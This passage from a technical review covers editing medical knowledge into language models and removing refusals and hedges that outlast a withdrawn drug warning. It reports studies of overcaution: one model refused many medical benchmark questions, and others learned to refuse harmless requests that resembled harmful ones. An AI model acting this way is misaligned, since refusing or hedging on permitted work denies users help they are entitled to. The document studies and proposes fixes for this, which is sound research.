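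### Editing answers to medical exam questions

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built MedEditBench from medical exam questions that a model had answered wrongly. They edited the right answer into the model, one question at a time, then tested it on the same question, a new clinical scenario that required the same knowledge, and an unrelated question it had previously answered correctly.

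The study tested six methods on three models and two sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 combinations, the edited model got the edited question right no more than half the time. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 100% to between 48.5% and 93%, although each model had received only one edit. The gap between these results and ROME's near-perfect scores may be partly due to scoring, because CounterFact only requires the new object to be more likely than the old one.

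The researchers got better results by giving the model a reference text, having it explain why the answer was correct, and using that explanation as the target of the edit. The average score rose by 7.7 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 11.3 on the 3-billion one and 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Editing with a passage could also help with withdrawals, because a passage can describe a removal in a way that a single object can't. For Chantix, the passage might cover the removal, the reason for it and the warning that remains. MedEditBench contains no withdrawn warnings, so a developer would have to test this. Longer passages also use more memory during editing, which makes large batches harder.

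### MedKIT: from recall to use

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest medical comparison. Its benchmark has 6,196 updates from cancer trials published between 1960 and 2026. Each update compares two treatments for a condition and labels the first as superior, inferior or no different. For example, one update labels fluorouracil with leucovorin as inferior to the same drugs plus irinotecan as a follow-up treatment for colon cancer. Because every update has one of three labels, MedKIT avoids the missing-object problem.

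The researchers updated five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using the 283 comparisons published from 2025 onwards, which the models were unlikely to have seen. They fed these in as 48 weekly batches and compared 12 methods. Each update came with questions of increasing difficulty:

- **Same question:** the model picks one of the three labels.
- **Paraphrase:** the question has the same meaning in different words.
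- **Reversed:** the question swaps the two treatments, so "inferior" becomes "superior".
- **Open comparison:** the model compares the treatments in its own words.
- **Treatment advice:** the model recommends a treatment for a patient, and the question names no drugs.

The figures below are percentage-point changes from before the updates, averaged over the five models. For the last two kinds of question, a language model scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100.

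| Family | Method | Same question | Paraphrase | Reversed | Open comparison | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| Editing weights | AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Editing with a memory | GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing with a memory | IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Editing with a memory | WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
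| Editing with a memory | MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Further training | Average of three LoRA methods | +59 | +47 | +24 | −2 | −1 |
| Retrieval | Keyword search | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | Correct comparison in the prompt | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Reference | Trial abstract in the prompt | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

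The twelfth method, in which the model writes and refines its own searches, did about as badly as the other retrieval methods. The paper's summary gives lower averages for further training (49, 36 and 19 points on the first three kinds of question) than its full results do, but the pattern is the same.

Most methods improved answers to the question used for the update. Further training and MEMOIR also did well on paraphrases, while GRACE and IKE lost nearly all their gains when the wording changed, which suggests they were matching the question's text. No method meaningfully improved open comparisons or treatment advice. Results were similar on general facts from Wikidata, where four of the methods improved direct recall by 38 to 75 points but none improved answers to questions that required combining facts.

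The two reference rows show whether the models could answer the harder questions when given the right evidence. Instead of relying on a search, these prompts included either the correct comparison or the abstract of the trial. The models improved by about 20 points on open comparisons and 34 to 40 on treatment advice. So they could use the information when it was in the prompt, but barely used it after an edit or further training.

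The gap in treatment advice may be somewhat exaggerated. The scoring gives a neutral mark to advice that mentions neither treatment, and the average before the updates was close to neutral. Evidence in the prompt names both drugs, which makes the model more likely to discuss them. But asking for advice without naming a drug is much like asking for a handout without mentioning the boxed warning. A developer who edits in "zero boxed warnings" should expect the least improvement on requests like these.

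The weak retrieval results don't apply to drug labels. Keyword search put the right trial among its top three results for 40% of the original questions but for none of the treatment advice questions, because those contained no drug names. A program that looks up the label for Chantix already has the drug's name. If the finished product can supply that label, the results in the reference rows favour supplying it over editing.

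Editing the weights also did the most damage to the models' other abilities. On questions about other cancers, scores fell by 27 points with MEMIT and 38 with AlphaEdit. On a wider test of knowledge and reasoning, they fell by an average of 36% and 79%. The equivalent losses were 10% or less for the methods with a memory and about 5% or less for further training. But MEMOIR, the best of the editing methods, was slow. It and two similar methods took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer the questions for one case, while methods that work with standard serving software mostly took 2 to 10 seconds.

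### Repeated edits

The FDA is revising hormone labels product by product, so a developer who relies on editing will have to edit the model many times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. As the edits accumulated, they increasingly altered neighbouring facts and undid earlier edits, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

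Chen and colleagues found that after 50 medical edits with MEMIT, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to 0, and its answers turned into strings of punctuation. With AlphaEdit, it still scored 76.5% after 100 edits. In MedKIT, however, AlphaEdit did more damage than MEMIT. The two studies used different edits, prompts and settings, and for one of MedKIT's models the researchers found no AlphaEdit setting that met their minimum for preserving other facts. A developer can't safely choose a method from one paper's ranking, and should test the edited model after every batch, including on subjects unrelated to medicine.

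Methods that leave the rest of the model intact can still lose earlier updates. In MedKIT, MEMOIR improved accuracy by 47 points on the newest updates but by only 17 on older ones. SEEKR, a form of further training that replays earlier examples, kept more, with gains of 51 points on the newest updates and 30 on older ones. GRACE lost nothing over time, but it improved accuracy by only 11 points on the newest updates and 13 on older ones.

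### Fine-tuning after an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after correcting it, perhaps to improve its tone or teach it a new task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive this. They edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning questions and checked the edits again, covering 254 combinations of model, method and data. Most edits became less reliable, but by very different amounts:

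| Model and 1,000 edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |

In the last row, training all the weights slightly raised the success rate even though the training data was unrelated to the edits, which a developer would find hard to predict. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, so freezing the edited layers doesn't protect the edits.

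It is therefore safer to make the edits after fine-tuning. The developer should keep the list of edits with the change records, reapply them to each new version of the model, and repeat the closed-book tests. A separate memory avoids some of this work, but MedREK's artificial tokens are trained to steer one model, so they would probably need retraining when that model changes.

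## Removing refusals and hedges that outlast the corrected fact

After an edit or fine-tuning, a model may state the current rule when asked but still put the old warning in a patient handout. Similarly, MedKIT's updates barely improved open-ended treatment advice. When the old warning persists, the developer has to find out where the model goes wrong between the fact and the advice.

### Fact, consequence, advice

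The tester asks for the fact, then for what follows from it, then for the advice. For a pharmacist with an old Estring handout, the questions could be:

1. Does the current US label for Estring have a boxed warning?
2. Our 2024 handout prints a boxed warning for Estring. Should the new edition print it?
3. Here is our 2024 handout. Please rewrite it to match the current label.

Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has just answered that the label has no boxed warning is more likely to omit the warning from its next answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a model is asked whether it would refuse a request and then given the request in a new conversation. The paper sorts the replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The two partial categories are useful here because a model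 may rewrite the handout but leave the old warning at the bottom.

The point where the answers diverge suggests which of the three causes is at work (outdated belief, hedging habit or trained refusal) and what to try first:

| Fact | Consequence | Advice | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeats the old warning | Outdated belief | Supply the label and the FDA notice |
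| Right | Wrong | Repeats the old warning | The model has the fact but doesn't apply it | Supply the notice; train on patient cases |
| Right | Right | Adds the old warning | Hedging habit | Change the instruction; train on answers without the extra warning |
| Right | Right | Declines | Trained refusal, or a block outside the model | Check the log; train on matched requests |

For the third row, the two answers in each training pair should differ only in the hedge. Both state the current label correctly, but the rejected answer also adds the withdrawn caution.

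The tester should also repeat the third request with a drug whose label never had such a warning. If the model hedges or declines there too, the problem is a general habit of caution, and more training on Estring won't fix it.

### Refusals from outside the model

Some refusals come from a filter that the provider runs alongside the model. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while none of the other three refused more than 0.4%. It was correct on 96.6% of the questions it answered, slightly above GPT-5's 96.0%. On a test of rare disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and it still refused 1,011 of those after the prompt was reworded to drop the clinical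 role.

Fable 5 refused 305 questions on another text benchmark, and judging by the logs, something seems to have blocked its output. For 266 of those questions, it returned a refusal code and no text. The other 39 responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the system still blocked them. A company that uses the model through an API can't remove such a block by training, so it should record the stop code with every answer and report false refusals to the provider. The refusals were concentrated in basic science and inherited metabolic disease, and the study didn't test drug label changes. Later versions may also behave differently.

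Fable 5 seems to be an exception. Models don't generally seem reluctant to discuss medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put open medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. Explicit refusal rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.44% for GPT-4o, and no model refused any question in English. *HealMed* counted only replies with no substantive information as refusals, so it would miss most hedges. Mo and colleagues also counted replies offering only general safety advice, and their automated check still found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers. The requests most at risk of refusal are probably those worded like ones a model should decline.

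### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

To teach a model to refuse, developers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse other requests that contain it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the harmful part of each training request and keeping the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then rewrote each harmless version three times, each time moving further from the original wording.

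They trained a version of Llama 3 that someone had stripped of its safety training, using this loss:

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

With α at 1, the model trains only on refusals. With α at 0.2, most of the weight is on helpful answers. The model refused these shares of the harmless requests:

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
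|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

All of these requests were harmless, but the model refused them less often as they grew less like the training text.

The remedy was to train on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. The model refused 1.0% of school mathematics problems after training with the matched examples and 95.8% after training with the general ones. On a set of hard harmless requests, it still refused 59.2% with the matched examples, compared with 99.9% with the general ones. The model was somewhat less safe with the matched examples, failing to refuse 8.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with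 1.4% with the general ones. Before any training, it failed to refuse 85.7%.

The examples had to match closely. When the researchers used versions with one detail dropped, the refusal rate for everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss polite deflections. The models were also small.

The pharmacist's request also resembles ones a model should decline, so the training set should put the two kinds side by side:

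| Decline | Carry out |
|---|---|
| Take the stroke exclusion out of our Estring handout. It puts customers off. | Take the boxed warning out of our Estring handout. The FDA approved a label without it. |
| Delete the tuberculosis step from our TNF inhibitor checklist. | Change the tuberculosis step in our risankizumab checklist from "must" to "consider". |
| Take the endometrial cancer warning out of our Divigel handout. The FDA has removed it. | Move the breast cancer warning out of the box in our Divigel handout and keep it further down. |

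The last row includes a false claim about the FDA so that the model learns to check such claims against the current label instead of complying whenever a user mentions an FDA removal. The developer also has to rerun the tests on harmful requests afterwards.

### The wording of the refusals

The refusals in the training data matter as well as the requests. In Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, a typical refusal has two parts: a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They trained four base models, which had no earlier chat training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, varying only how the refusals were written. They then tested the models on harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. These are the shares that two of the models answered:

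| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 40% | 52% |
| Stock statement only | 46% | 55% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% |
| Reason that names the request | 75% | 84% |

The models also answered slightly more of the truly harmful requests. They answered 0 to 2% with the usual refusals and 4 to 8% with reasons that named the request.

Kim and Kim think the stock statement encourages models to react to single words. To test this, they added the statement only to refusals of requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "drug", the share of harmless drug questions that Llama answered fell from 80% to 70%. That drop is only five questions out of 50 and could be chance, but the share also fell for each of the other four words they tried. Opening every refusal with "Thank you for asking!" lowered Llama's overall answer rate from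 65% to 45%, so a fixed opening seems to do harm even when it contains no refusal.

When a model should keep a warning, its training answer should give the specific reason. "The Estring leaflet still says not to use the ring after a stroke, so the handout needs that line" is better than "I can't remove safety information from medical material", because the second reason would also justify keeping the withdrawn boxed warning. The training answers should also open in different ways.

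A developer who can't fine-tune can put examples in the prompt. When Kim and Kim did this with two sample refusals, Llama answered 83% of the harmless look-alikes if the samples contained only reasons, and 59% if they also contained the stock statement. These were base models again, so the effect on a finished chatbot needs testing.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A model can refuse because it lacks an answer or because it treats the request as unsafe, and the two refusals can look alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds using 213 sets of four similar requests. In one set, a request might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for the number of a real private person, which it shouldn't give. The other two requests are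 acceptable versions of these.

They recorded the internal activity of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model finished reading a request. For each kind of refusal, they calculated

direction = average of (activity on the refused request − activity on its acceptable version)

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, when guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

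Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. This would explain why correcting a fact can leave a refusal in place, though that is an inference, since the study didn't correct any facts. If the model declined to describe Estring's label because it lacked the information, the new label removes the reason. But the model may have declined to edit the handout because the request resembled ones it had learned to treat as unsafe, and the request would still resemble them after the label changed.

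It also suggests that the reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of the cause. A refusal might cite uncertainty about the current label even though the model can give that label correctly in another conversation. Comparing the model's answers to the three questions is more reliable than asking it why it refused.

Techniques that strip out refusals wholesale do not separate withdrawn cautions from standing ones.

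### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer models were less cautious than older ones, which suggests that caution is not simply hard to train out. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 health questions drawn from common internet searches, repeating each question three times. They checked the answers for disclaimers, meaning statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

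| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models released in the same year could differ widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none.

The study is less informative about drug warnings. In 2022, 80.7% of answers on mental health had a disclaimer, but only 0.3% of answers on medication safety and interactions did, so disclaimers could hardly become rarer on the questions most like those about Estring. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, a common hedge.

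The study could not determine what caused the decline, which it describes as a danger to patients. Developers may have trained disclaimers out on purpose, or the disclaimers may have faded as a side effect of other training. Either way, models can lose a cautious habit in all their answers. A developer correcting the Estring answer needs the model to drop one caution and keep the one beside it, and the study has no evidence on such selective removal.

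### Keeping the rule in a written policy

A developer can keep cautions in a written policy instead of relying on habits from training. The developer either puts the policy in the model's prompt or trains the model on it until the model can reason from it. In principle, the developer can then change a rule by editing the text.

The largest developers publish general documents of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already discourages some needless caution. In one example, a user asks for help with a knife technique, and a reply that only recommends professional guidance counts as a violation. It also tells models to help translate, paraphrase or summarise material the user supplies, even restricted material, so editing a pharmacy handout should be an easy case.

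Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including medical advice. The withdrawal of a caution would fit better in such a guideline than in the constitution.

But changing the text doesn't immediately change the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind updates, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. People can also misread a change in the text. After OpenAI revised its usage policies in October 2025, rumors spread that ChatGPT could no longer give medical advice. The Decoder reported that OpenAI denied this and said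 the model's behavior had not changed. Those policies cover what people may do with the products, so a revision needn't affect the model at all.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a rule has reached the model. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training, and that the sources of the extra guidelines are unclear. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report how closely their models follow their published documents.

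In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering every section of the Model Spec that concerns text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They expected some improvement simply because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. That fits the idea that models keep following the rules in force when they were trained, but the overall scores don't separate revised rules from unchanged ones.

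### Do models follow a revised policy?

Putting the policy in the prompt avoids the wait for training, but models still make mistakes in applying it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a policy averaging about 20 rules and asked which ones a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. A single missed rule counts as failure, and judging a conversation is a different task from writing a handout. But a withdrawn caution often works like an exception ("include boxed warnings, but not this one for this product"), so the drop to 35.3% is a reason to keep such a policy short and plain.

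Studies of policy updates mostly add rules. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a model that screens requests and reads the rules each time did equally well on its original rules and on ones its developers added later. *PolicyMem* (2026) tested a system that stores policies in a separate memory. With only 50 examples of each new policy, the system identified which policy a text had violated with 93% of the performance of full training. Neither study removed a rule to see whether the system stopped applying it. The content moderation experiment by Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing this, but it replaced a whole approach to moderation. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that withdraws a single medical caution from a policy and keeps the ones around it.

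Until someone does, developers can at least avoid writing policies that go out of date. A rule that lists Estring's dangers must be edited whenever the FDA changes the label, whereas a rule such as "include the boxed warning if the current label has one, and don't add one from memory" can stay the same, provided that retrieval supplies the label. If a policy names a caution that an authority later withdraws, the developer should replace that line with a statement that the caution was withdrawn, for the same reason that retrieval should include the FDA notice.

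The developer can test the policy by running the same requests with no policy, the old policy and the new one. Half the requests should concern the withdrawn caution and half a related caution that still stands. The withdrawn caution should appear under the old policy and disappear under the new one, while the related one should appear under both. If the answers are the same under all three conditions, the policy text has no effect. If both cautions disappear under the new policy, the model has wrongly extended the withdrawal to the caution that still stands.
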